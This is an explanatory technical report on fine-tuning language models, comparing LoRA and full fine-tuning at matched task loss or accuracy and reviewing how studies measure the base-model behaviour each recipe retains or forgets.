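# Fine-tuning recipes that match on task loss but keep different amounts of base-model behaviour

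## What it means for two fine-tuned models to match on the task

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In a language model, earlier training on a large amount of text has already set the weights, which are millions or billions of numerical parameters. Someone who wants the model to solve school mathematics or answer legal questions collects examples of good answers and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar ones. The adjustment also changes the model's behaviour outside the task. It may refuse fewer dangerous requests, write shorter replies, or get worse at translation. Several experiments have found that two people can start from the same model and the same examples, reach equally good scores on the task, and still end up with models that differ in these other respects.

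In this report, the *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning in question, whether it was a raw text predictor or already an assistant. *Retention* is how much of its behaviour outside the task the fine-tuned model keeps, and *forgetting* is the loss of that behaviour. The *recipe* is every choice in a fine-tuning run except the data.

### The task loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the trainer supplies a prompt x with an example answer y, and changes the weights so that each correct next token of the answer becomes more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer tokens, which training tries to make as large as possible. Dividing by the number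 of tokens N and flipping the sign gives the task loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The term inside the sum is the log-probability of the t-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. A correct token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2.

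The loss is an average over tokens, so two models can have the same loss but give individual tokens different probabilities. Suppose one model gives both tokens of a two-token answer probability 0.5, while another gives the first 0.25 and the second 1. Both have a loss of 0.69. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) reports that teaching new facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, changed the spread of losses across tokens in a way that the mean did not reveal.

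### The recipe

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) lists the decisions required in every run: learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, low-rank adapters or full fine-tuning, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and the data. The relevant comparisons here are between runs on the same data. Replay, which mixes old or self-generated text into the training set to preserve the model's earlier behaviour, is a separate kind of remedy because it changes the data.

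The learning rate is the size of each training step. *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, says it is usually the most important setting. The batch size is the number of examples the trainer averages over before taking a step. An epoch is one pass through the data. With 5,000 examples, an epoch takes about 313 steps at batch size 16 and about 79 at batch size 64. O'Neill and colleagues found that over one epoch the smaller batch reaches the lower loss because it takes more steps. The seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights.

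That leaves the method. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, the count of independent directions the adapter may use, and alpha sets how strongly the adapter's output counts. B starts at zero and A at random values, so before the first step the product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model.

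Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 weights in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers for the same matrix, or 0.78% as many. The product BA can still alter every entry of W', though not independently, so training 128 times fewer numbers doesn't mean that LoRA changes the model 128 times less.

Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same settings isn't fair. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the best learning rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best one for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues, using other models and data, put the ratio at about 33. At a shared learning rate, one of the two methods is probably badly tuned, so any difference in retention could simply reflect that one model had learned the task and the other hadn't. This is a reason to compare models that match on the task.

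### Why equal loss leaves behaviour open

A model with two weights shows the problem. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with base weights (0, 1). Every training and validation input has the form (k, k), and the correct output is 3k. On these inputs the model outputs (w₁ + w₂)k, so its error is zero whenever the weights add up to 3. The weights (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−50, 53) therefore all fit the training and validation data equally well.

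The training method determines which zero-loss weights the model ends up with. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Both weights affect the error equally here, so gradient descent on both raises them by equal amounts, from (0, 1) to (1, 2). A method that can change only w₁ has to raise it by 2, and ends at (2, 1). Both models have zero training loss and zero validation loss.

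| Input | Base model (0, 1) | Both weights trained (1, 2) | Only w₁ trained (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the task | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Which model kept more of the base model's behaviour depends on the probe, meaning the input used to test for change. On (0, 1), the model with one trained weight still gives the base answer and the other does not. On (1, 0), both outputs have moved, but the model with two trained weights has moved less. On (1, −1), the model with two trained weights gives exactly the base answer, while the other model's output has changed sign. Averaging over probes doesn't settle the question either. Over (0, 1) and (1, 0), the outputs moved by 1 and 1 in the model with two trained weights and by 0 and 2 in the model with one. The average change is the same for both, but the average squared change is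 smaller for the model with two trained weights.

The first of these endpoints follows from a general rule, which *Deep learning* (2021) states for linear models with squared error. If gradient descent reaches a zero-loss solution, it reaches the one closest to where it started. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move at right angles to them. In the toy example, all the inputs lie along (1, 1), so training both weights did not change the model's answer on (1, −1), which is at right angles to them.

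Modern networks generally share the toy example's surplus of solutions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), many settings of the weights have exactly the same training loss but can differ in how they behave on test data and in sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly. The toy example differs from LoRA fine-tuning in other ways, because language models are not linear and LoRA restricts the number of directions in which the weights can change, not which weights can change.

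The clearest early demonstration that loss doesn't fully determine a language model's behaviour came from pretraining. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known sources so that they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models close to that minimum and then tested them on classification tasks. Models with almost the same validation loss scored differently if one had trained for longer after its loss stopped falling, was larger, or used a training algorithm designed to worsen later performance. These results aren't evidence about forgetting, because Liu and colleagues measured how well the models learned new tasks, not how much old behaviour they kept.

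### Training loss, validation loss and task accuracy

When a paper reports that two models do equally well on a task, it matters a great deal what was equal.

Equal training loss is the weakest basis for saying that two models match on the task. It is easy to arrange by stopping one run a little earlier or later, and a model can reach a low training loss by memorising individual answers. If one model has memorised answers and the other has learned a method that works on new problems, they have not learned the same task. A difference in how much base-model behaviour they keep may then have more to do with what they learned than with the recipe.

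Validation loss is the same formula applied to examples held out from training, and it is the best of the available matches. Memorising training answers doesn't lower it, it uses every token of every answer, and it registers small changes in confidence. Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by loss instead of by grading sampled answers, partly because loss gives cleaner results. Loss is also a limited guide to answer quality. O'Neill and colleagues had a judge model grade answers from about 220 fine-tuned models. When the base model, dataset and method were fixed, lower loss went with better grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 would be perfect agreement). This relation did not hold between untuned models from two different families. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse grades. Comparing LoRA with full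 fine-tuning falls between these cases, because the base model is the same but the method is not.

Exact ties in validation loss are rare, and "nearly equal" usually means a gap about as small as the one O'Neill and colleagues found. In their 72 paired comparisons, full fine-tuning always did at least as well as LoRA, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model.

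Task accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is often what a user cares about. It comes from unseen problems, which makes it better evidence than training loss, but it ignores how confident the model is. If a model gives the right answers to three yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, it gets two of the three right, with an average loss of 0.55. Tripling the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities changes them to about 0.98, 0.98 and 0.07. The model still gets the same two right, but the loss rises to 0.88 because it is now confidently wrong on the third. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates the effect of which answer the model favours from the effect of how strongly it favours it. Loss responds to both, and accuracy only to the first. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy can even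 improve while validation loss gets worse, as *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) observes, since the score depends only on how the options compare with one another.

Two models can match in accuracy but differ widely in loss. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen et al., 2025) compares two checkpoints (saved states) from the same fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. The checkpoints scored 75.6% and 76.4% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, but the second had about 4.5 times the perplexity on the reference solutions, a loss gap of roughly 1.5 nats per token. Some of that gap may be harmless, because a mathematics problem has many valid solutions and the loss is measured only on the reference one. A model can assign that solution a low probability and still reach the right answer another way.

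Accuracy is also noisy. GSM8K has about 1,320 test questions, so a score near 76% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. The two checkpoints' scores differ by much less than that. Even two models with the same reported accuracy could differ by a point or two in true accuracy.

### How researchers measure retention

The most direct check is to measure loss on text like the base model's pretraining data. If the loss has risen, the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) did this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* for RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, using a sample of its own pretraining data.

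A model can also change a lot with little loss of accuracy. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 general instruction examples. Its accuracy on ARC, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it agreed with the base model's answer on just 67.2% of the questions. It had lost some right answers and gained others. Kalajdzievski therefore measures forgetting by how much probability the fine-tuned model gives to the tokens the base model would have predicted, whether or not those are correct.

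KL divergence is a close relative that compares the whole set of probabilities. With p for the base model's probabilities and q for the fine-tuned model's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

summed over all possible next tokens v. It is zero when the two models agree completely. If the base model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, it comes to 0.37. Such measures count every change, including improvements.

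General benchmarks are standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, and their answers are scored only as right or wrong. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses five of them and defines forgetting as the average decline, counting any gain as zero. A model that gains 10 points on one test, loses 10 on another and stays the same on the other three therefore has a forgetting score of 2 points, even though its average benchmark score hasn't changed.

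Measuring refusal behaviour requires two numbers. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the share of 320 harmful prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that it refuses. With only the first number, a model that refuses everything looks perfect, and a model that has broken down and writes nonsense also looks safe.

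The method of counting refusals can also favour one recipe over another. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts, and has a language model judge each reply instead of searching for stock refusal phrases. Phrase matching misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on the model's style. If one recipe changes how a model words its refusals and another doesn't, phrase matching will wrongly count refusals as lost under the first recipe.

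Studies of forgetting pay the least attention to tone and helpfulness. Of the 13 earlier studies tabulated in *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for forgetting, nine measured knowledge, two measured willingness to answer, and none measured style or how much of the useful information a reply contains. This omission can matter. In one of the paper's runs, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on legal data gained 0.4% on a knowledge benchmark and 0.7% on a test of instruction following, while its multilingual scores fell by 16.4% and its verbosity by 4.3%. CapTrack uses a judge model to rate how completely a reply covers what it should, but it assesses style mainly through length, hedging, directness and formatting, so it would show little change if a model became colder but not briefer.

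## LoRA and full fine-tuning on code and mathematics

In early 2024, Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model with LoRA and found that forgetting rose in step with the fall in task loss, which was evidence that the recipe made little difference to forgetting. A larger study later that year concluded that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. In many of its runs, though, LoRA had also learned less, so the two findings disagree less than they seem to.

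### A straight line from task loss to forgetting

Kalajdzievski used two datasets. OpenOrca consists of instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other dataset came from 100 news articles more recent than the model. On each dataset Kalajdzievski trained six LoRA adapters, with ranks from 8 to 256, for 260 steps of 32 examples. The forgetting score, taken on Wikipedia text, is higher the less the fine-tuned model agrees with the base model's predictions. With F for this score and L for the task loss, a straight line fitted the results:

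$$F = s - cL$$

On OpenOrca, c was about 1.73 and s about 2.05. On the news articles they were about 1.06 and 3.13. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles. For a model with a task loss of 0.75 on OpenOrca it gives a forgetting score of 0.75, and if training continues until the loss is 0.70, the score rises to 0.83. (The score isn't zero even for the base model, which doesn't give its own predictions a probability of 1.)

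If this line held for every recipe, two models with the same task loss would have forgotten the same amount, and the only way to forget less would be to learn the task less well. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor changing the number of trained parameters avoids this trade-off.

The main runs were a weak test of the idea because they differed only in rank and length, and Kalajdzievski reports no comparison of learning rates. An appendix adds other methods on OpenOrca. Full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks of 1,000 and 2,500 stayed close to the line. Training only the top three layers caused more forgetting than the task loss predicted, and so did IA3, which trains about 1.1 million numbers that rescale the model's internal signals. Across these additional runs, the line accounted for only 18.5% of the variation, while a formula based on the number of trained parameters and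 the number of steps accounted for 87%. So the method could matter at equal loss, although LoRA and full fine-tuning happened to lie near the same line.

Even the rank-8 adapters, which forgot least, refused fewer harmful requests than the base model. Kalajdzievski read the replies to 50 such requests and counted 32 refusals from the base model, 24 after training on news and 16 after training on OpenOrca. The prompts printed in the paper already include the first words of a compliant answer, which may be why the base model refused so few. On ARC, a science test, training on news did more damage than training on OpenOrca, so a single forgetting score can't show which behaviour a model has lost.

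### Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on harder material. They trained Llama-2-7B, a base model that only predicts text, on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. In continued pretraining, the model goes on predicting ordinary documents, here up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages containing mathematics. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. For this they used Magicoder-Evol-Instruct for code (about 110,000 examples, 73 million tokens) and MetaMathQA for mathematics (395,000 examples, 103 million tokens).

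In each of these four settings, Biderman and colleagues ran full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The adapters covered all the main weight matrices, and alpha was twice the rank. They first searched for a good learning rate for each method, then trained separate instruction-tuned models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, with one run per condition.

They measured learning by accuracy on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in which the model's program has to pass a series of tests. They measured retention by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, which involve choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), and answering school science questions (ARC-Challenge). Guessing would average about 0.33.

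Full fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than LoRA on code. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning, its retention score was 0.414, compared with 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, it was 0.545, compared with 0.617 for LoRA at rank 256. On mathematics, the two methods had nearly the same retention scores. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning, full fine-tuning scored 0.559 and LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.567. In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning scored 0.613 and LoRA scored 0.616.

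The code figures for rank 64 are often not a fair guide to how much LoRA retains when it learns as much as full fine-tuning, because adapters of rank 16 and 64 didn't reach full fine-tuning's HumanEval scores. After four epochs, rank 16 solved 35.8% of the problems and rank 64 solved 41.7%, while full fine-tuning solved 47.0%. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that has changed less will usually have forgotten less. They considered it more informative to ask whether LoRA can reach the same task score and still keep more of the base model's behaviour.

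### Learning plotted against forgetting

To answer that, they plotted each trained model as a dot, with task accuracy on the vertical axis and retention on the horizontal axis. Longer training or a higher LoRA rank generally moves a model up and to the left, since it learns more and forgets more. Joining the dots for one method gives a curve. If LoRA and full fine-tuning share a curve, LoRA retains more only when it has learned less, and stopping full fine-tuning earlier would give much the same result. If LoRA's curve lies further to the right, LoRA retains more at the same task accuracy.

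The table below pairs models with similar task accuracy, using results from the paper's tables. All the LoRA models have rank 256. The last row comes from an additional experiment on Tülu-v2-mix, a dataset of about 326,000 examples that includes conversation, mathematics, science and code.

| Training | LoRA run | Full fine-tuning run | Task accuracy, LoRA / full | Retention, LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
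| Code, continued pretraining | 20 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 0.224 / 0.218 | 0.617 / 0.599 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 0.498 / 0.497 | 0.631 / 0.446 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 16 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 0.203 / 0.224 | 0.620 / 0.629 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 2 epochs | 1 epoch | 0.607 / 0.604 | 0.607 / 0.598 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 16 epochs | 16 epochs | 0.594 / 0.599 | 0.567 / 0.559 |
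| Mixed instructions (GSM8K score) | 4 epochs | 2 epochs | 0.335 / 0.324 | 0.649 / 0.660 |

In five of the six rows, the retention scores differ by less than 0.02, and full fine-tuning kept more in two of those five. Each condition was run only once, so gaps this small could come from the random seed. For most of these datasets, then, the two methods retain nearly the same amount when they have learned the same amount, and LoRA retains more at the end of training largely because it has learned less.

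Code instruction tuning is the clear exception. LoRA and full fine-tuning solved almost exactly the same share of problems, but LoRA's retention score was 0.185 higher. Full fine-tuning had trained for eight epochs and LoRA for four, which explains only part of the gap. After four epochs, full fine-tuning scored 0.470 on HumanEval and 0.512 on retention, both lower than LoRA's scores.

The match on task accuracy is approximate. With 164 problems, a HumanEval score near 50% has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points. The match also depends on how much randomness is used in sampling answers, and the scores above used little. When Biderman and colleagues compared the models at four epochs with more randomness, full fine-tuning solved more problems than LoRA unless each model had at least 64 attempts per problem. But a small error in matching can't explain the difference in retention.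 Full fine-tuning's retention score had already fallen to 0.595 after one epoch, below LoRA's score after four, so no full fine-tuning run in this series kept as much as the LoRA run in the table.

LoRA also reduced forgetting more than weight decay or attention dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and attention dropout randomly switches off some of the model's internal connections. Full fine-tuning forgot about as much with either method as without it.

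The models also differed in how varied their answers were. Biderman and colleagues generated 50 programs for each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct programs than the base model, and LoRA was in between. This measure is crude because it treats programs that differ only in spacing as distinct, but it concerns a kind of retention that the multiple-choice tests can't detect.

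One possible reason for the difference is that full fine-tuning changes the weights in more independent directions than LoRA can. For continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues calculated the rank, or number of independent directions, needed to capture 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's change to each weight matrix. It was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks. They didn't repeat the calculation for instruction tuning, where LoRA had its largest advantage. The result also doesn't prove that the task needs such a high rank, because full fine-tuning isn't constrained to find a low-rank solution even if one exists.

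### How the learning rate was chosen

Biderman and colleagues chose learning rates by task score. For full fine-tuning, they chose 5 × 10⁻⁵ on code, 1 × 10⁻⁵ on mathematics and 5 × 10⁻⁶ on the mixed instructions. LoRA's retention advantage was largest where the full fine-tuning rate was highest, and at the lowest rate full fine-tuning initially retained more than LoRA. The datasets also differed, so this pattern only suggests that the learning rate affected retention. On code, two other learning rates gave full fine-tuning at least 90% of its best score, but the comparison with LoRA didn't include them. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have retained more while scoring almost as well on the task.

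Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this idea in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. They trained models at many learning rates, saved checkpoints along the way, and for each method kept the checkpoints with the best combinations of learning and retention. They did this for GPT-2 small, which they pretrained themselves, on mathematics, code and general instructions, measuring learning by validation loss on the task and forgetting by loss on pretraining text. This makes the comparison closer to a true match than one based on accuracy. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned the task at least as well. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better combinations than lower ones.

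They got the same ordering with Llama-2-7B after one epoch of MetaMathQA, using tests of mathematical ability and general knowledge. When they kept only the best learning rate for the task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if the learning rate is lower.

This weakens the general claim that LoRA is better at preserving the base model, but it doesn't settle the case of code instruction tuning. The 7-billion-parameter comparison used mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had found hardly any advantage for LoRA. Liu, Wang and Zhang used the code dataset only to train GPT-2 small, a far weaker model. The most useful missing experiment is to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct at a range of learning rates and measure retention at each one.

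Their result for full fine-tuning also depended on using the same optimiser for fine-tuning as for pretraining. When they pretrained GPT-2 with AdamW, the most common optimiser, and fine-tuned it with Muon, a newer one, the model forgot more at the same task loss. The same happened when they pretrained with Muon and fine-tuned with AdamW. With SGD, a simpler optimiser, the model could learn the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

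Liu, Wang and Zhang explain this with an approximation. Near the end of pretraining, small weight changes hardly affect the pretraining loss to first order, so the damage depends on its curvature. After some simplification, the forgetting caused by a change ΔW to one weight matrix is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta W x\|^2\right]$$

where x is the signal that enters this matrix when the model reads pretraining text, and the average is over such text. The expression is half the average squared change in the matrix's output. A large weight change can therefore be harmless if it barely affects these outputs. Pretraining with AdamW leaves sparser signals, in which fewer entries are large, than pretraining with Muon. Liu, Wang and Zhang argue that updates from the same family of optimisers suit those signals, and that LoRA's two-matrix structure can't match them as well.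 The argument relies on strong assumptions, including that the task loss changes linearly with the weights, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

An optimiser mismatch probably doesn't explain why full fine-tuning caused so much forgetting in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, because they used Lion, which Liu, Wang and Zhang place in the same family as AdamW.

### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

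Later work also challenged the claim that LoRA learns less. In 2025 Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu3, an instruction dataset, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. They varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and tried several learning rates for each setting. At high ranks the loss fell along nearly the same curve as in full fine-tuning. Each run passed through the data only once, so repeated examples could not have lowered the loss.

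The match depended on the adapter being large enough for the data. Low-rank adapters followed the common curve at first and then fell behind, the smallest ones soonest. Their loss kept falling, but each further step reduced it by less. Thinking Machines give a rough way to estimate the limit by comparing what a network can store, about 2 bits per parameter, with what memorising a typical dataset takes, at most about 1 bit per token.

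This estimate fits much of what Biderman and colleagues found. On Llama-2-7B, a rank-256 adapter on all the main matrices has about 640 million parameters and could store about 1.3 billion bits. That is ample for 73 million tokens of code instructions, where rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, but far too little for 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, where it fell behind. A rank-16 adapter could store about 80 million bits, close to the upper estimate for the instruction datasets. The estimate can't predict results precisely, because learning a general skill takes less capacity than memorising every example.

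Thinking Machines also found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap in loss widened as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't narrow it. They suspect that training a product of two matrices is harder than training the whole matrix directly. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the problem is often avoidable. Biderman and colleagues used fairly large batches in instruction tuning, with 192 examples for code and 768 for mathematics. This may have worsened LoRA's results, but it can't be the main reason for the poor code results at low rank, because LoRA came closer to full fine-tuning on mathematics, where the batches were larger.

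The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more than the number of trained parameters. A language model's layers contain attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even when both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no further benefit. Biderman and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on code. If a study puts adapters only on the attention matrices and finds that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, the placement of the adapters may be the reason.

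### The tenfold learning rate

Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rates for 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula to the results. In that formula, the best LoRA rate is 9.8 times the best full fine-tuning rate. In their earlier searches, Biderman and colleagues found a ratio of 10 on code and 20 on mathematics.

The ratio seems to be higher in short runs, perhaps 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. This is because the adapter's matrix B starts close to zero, so changes to A have almost no effect on the model's output at first. As B grows, the same change to A has a larger effect, so the effective step size increases during training. A short run needs a higher nominal learning rate to compensate for the slow start.

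The number 10 also depends on how the adapter is scaled. Thinking Machines used the standard multiplier alpha/r with alpha fixed at 32, so the multiplier shrinks as the rank rises. Biderman and colleagues set alpha to twice the rank in their main runs, which fixes the multiplier at 2. At rank 256 this is 16 times the Thinking Machines value, so the same learning rate changes the model much faster.

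*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives how the best learning rate depends on LoRA's multiplier and initialization. If the multiplier is proportional to 1/r, where r is the rank, the best rate should be the same at every rank. If the multiplier is fixed, the best rate should be proportional to 1/√r, so a rank 16 times as high needs a quarter of the rate. If the multiplier is 1 and A starts at zero instead of B, the best LoRA rate should be close to the best rate for full fine-tuning. The tenfold ratio between the two rates is therefore a useful rule for the usual LoRA settings, but it does not apply to every adapter.

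The ratio is hard to measure exactly because loss changes little around the best learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues, who estimated it at about 33, found that using one LoRA rate for all their models raised loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each model. Runs at noticeably different learning rates can therefore have nearly the same validation loss, but this result doesn't show that they forget the same amount.

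O'Neill and colleagues' other results support the view that LoRA can learn almost as much as full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size. With their default settings, LoRA's validation loss was on average 0.008 nats higher than full fine-tuning's in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 0.003 nats higher in the 32-billion-parameter model. On 5,000 examples, rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, but rank 128 was at most 0.0008 nats better than rank 64.

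Thinking Machines measured how well each model learned but did not test how much it kept of its earlier behaviour, so the loss match can't show that LoRA and full fine-tuning lead to the same model. It does show that a comparison at equal loss is practical. Shuttleworth and colleagues had already compared the methods at equal accuracy and found differences in the weights. In one later experiment that trained small models to a fixed target loss, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

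### Different ranks on newer models

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, compared LoRA at ranks from 8 to 128 with full fine-tuning on two newer models that were already trained as assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model separately on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; GSM8K; and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The figures below are each model's accuracy on the task it was trained for.

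| Model and task | Base model | LoRA, lowest to highest | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 37.0% | 57.2–57.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.7% | 65.4–71.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 45.5% | 50.8–51.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 31.2% | 65.5–66.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 58.3% | 66.9–75.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 11.3% | 21.2–32.1% | 27.7% |

Rank hardly affected the MMLU scores, but on GSM8K both models did best at rank 64. Rathore and colleagues recommend ranks of 32 to 64 as a starting point.

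The Llama results on GSM8K are the most relevant to retention. The base model was already good at these problems, and training on GSM8K's own solutions made it worse. Full fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by 25 percentage points, and LoRA lowered it by between 11 and 16. LoRA evidently preserved more of an existing skill, but the runs weren't matched on loss or accuracy. Rathore and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all their runs. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so it may have preserved more skill only because it changed the model less. They also put adapters only on the attention matrices, which would limit the change further.

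Some of the gains in the table probably have little to do with knowledge. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference text, so a right answer in different words scored zero. The base Qwen model scored 11.3% on MedMCQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. After LoRA training on those medical questions, its GSM8K score rose from 58.3% to 77.5%, higher than after any run that trained it on GSM8K itself. This gain seems more likely to come from better answer formatting than from better arithmetic.

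The same training had the opposite effect on Llama, whose GSM8K score fell from 81.7% to 74.4%. Its score on MathQA, another mathematics test, fell from 31.2% to 21.0%, while its score on legal questions rose from 34.3% to 58.2%. Rathore and colleagues compared these scores on other tasks only with the base model's, so the results show that LoRA can cause forgetting, but not whether it caused less than full fine-tuning.

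## LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal accuracy: differences inside the weights

Two models can have the same task accuracy and very different weights. Shuttleworth et al. (first posted in 2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025) compared LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that did about equally well on their tasks. The LoRA weight matrices contained strong new directions that full fine-tuning rarely produced, and these directions caused part of LoRA's forgetting.

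The paper mainly studies two models. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text rather than writing it, on six tasks. For LLaMA2-7B, they used Biderman and colleagues' checkpoints for code and mathematics.

### How to find a new direction in a weight matrix

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into a sum of simple pieces:

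$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and outputs the result along another direction uᵢ. The v directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. σᵢ is the singular value, or strength, of the piece, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are. Ignoring sign, it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. If fine-tuning only adjusts the existing matrix, each strong direction afterwards should have a close counterpart among the original ones. An intruder dimension has none. With xᵢ for the original directions, a direction yⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

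$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where ε is a chosen threshold. To count intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues decompose the original and the fine-tuned matrix, take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned one, and compare each with every output direction of the original. They add up the intruders over all the matrices in the model, and repeat the count for a range of thresholds.

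In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction can differ greatly from every one of the original directions, even though together they span the whole space. A direction spread evenly over 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them, and the squares of these cosines still add up to 1. In two dimensions, by comparison, any direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of the two axes. For a direction chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine is typically only about 0.06.

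LoRA tends to create such directions because it concentrates its change in a small number of directions. Suppose two updates have the same total size of 20, measured as the square root of the sum of squared strengths. One is spread evenly over 400 directions, each with a strength of 1, and the other over 16 directions, each with a strength of 5. If the strongest direction in the original matrix has a strength of 4, the 16 new directions could rank above all the original ones, while the 400 weak ones would only shift the directions already there.

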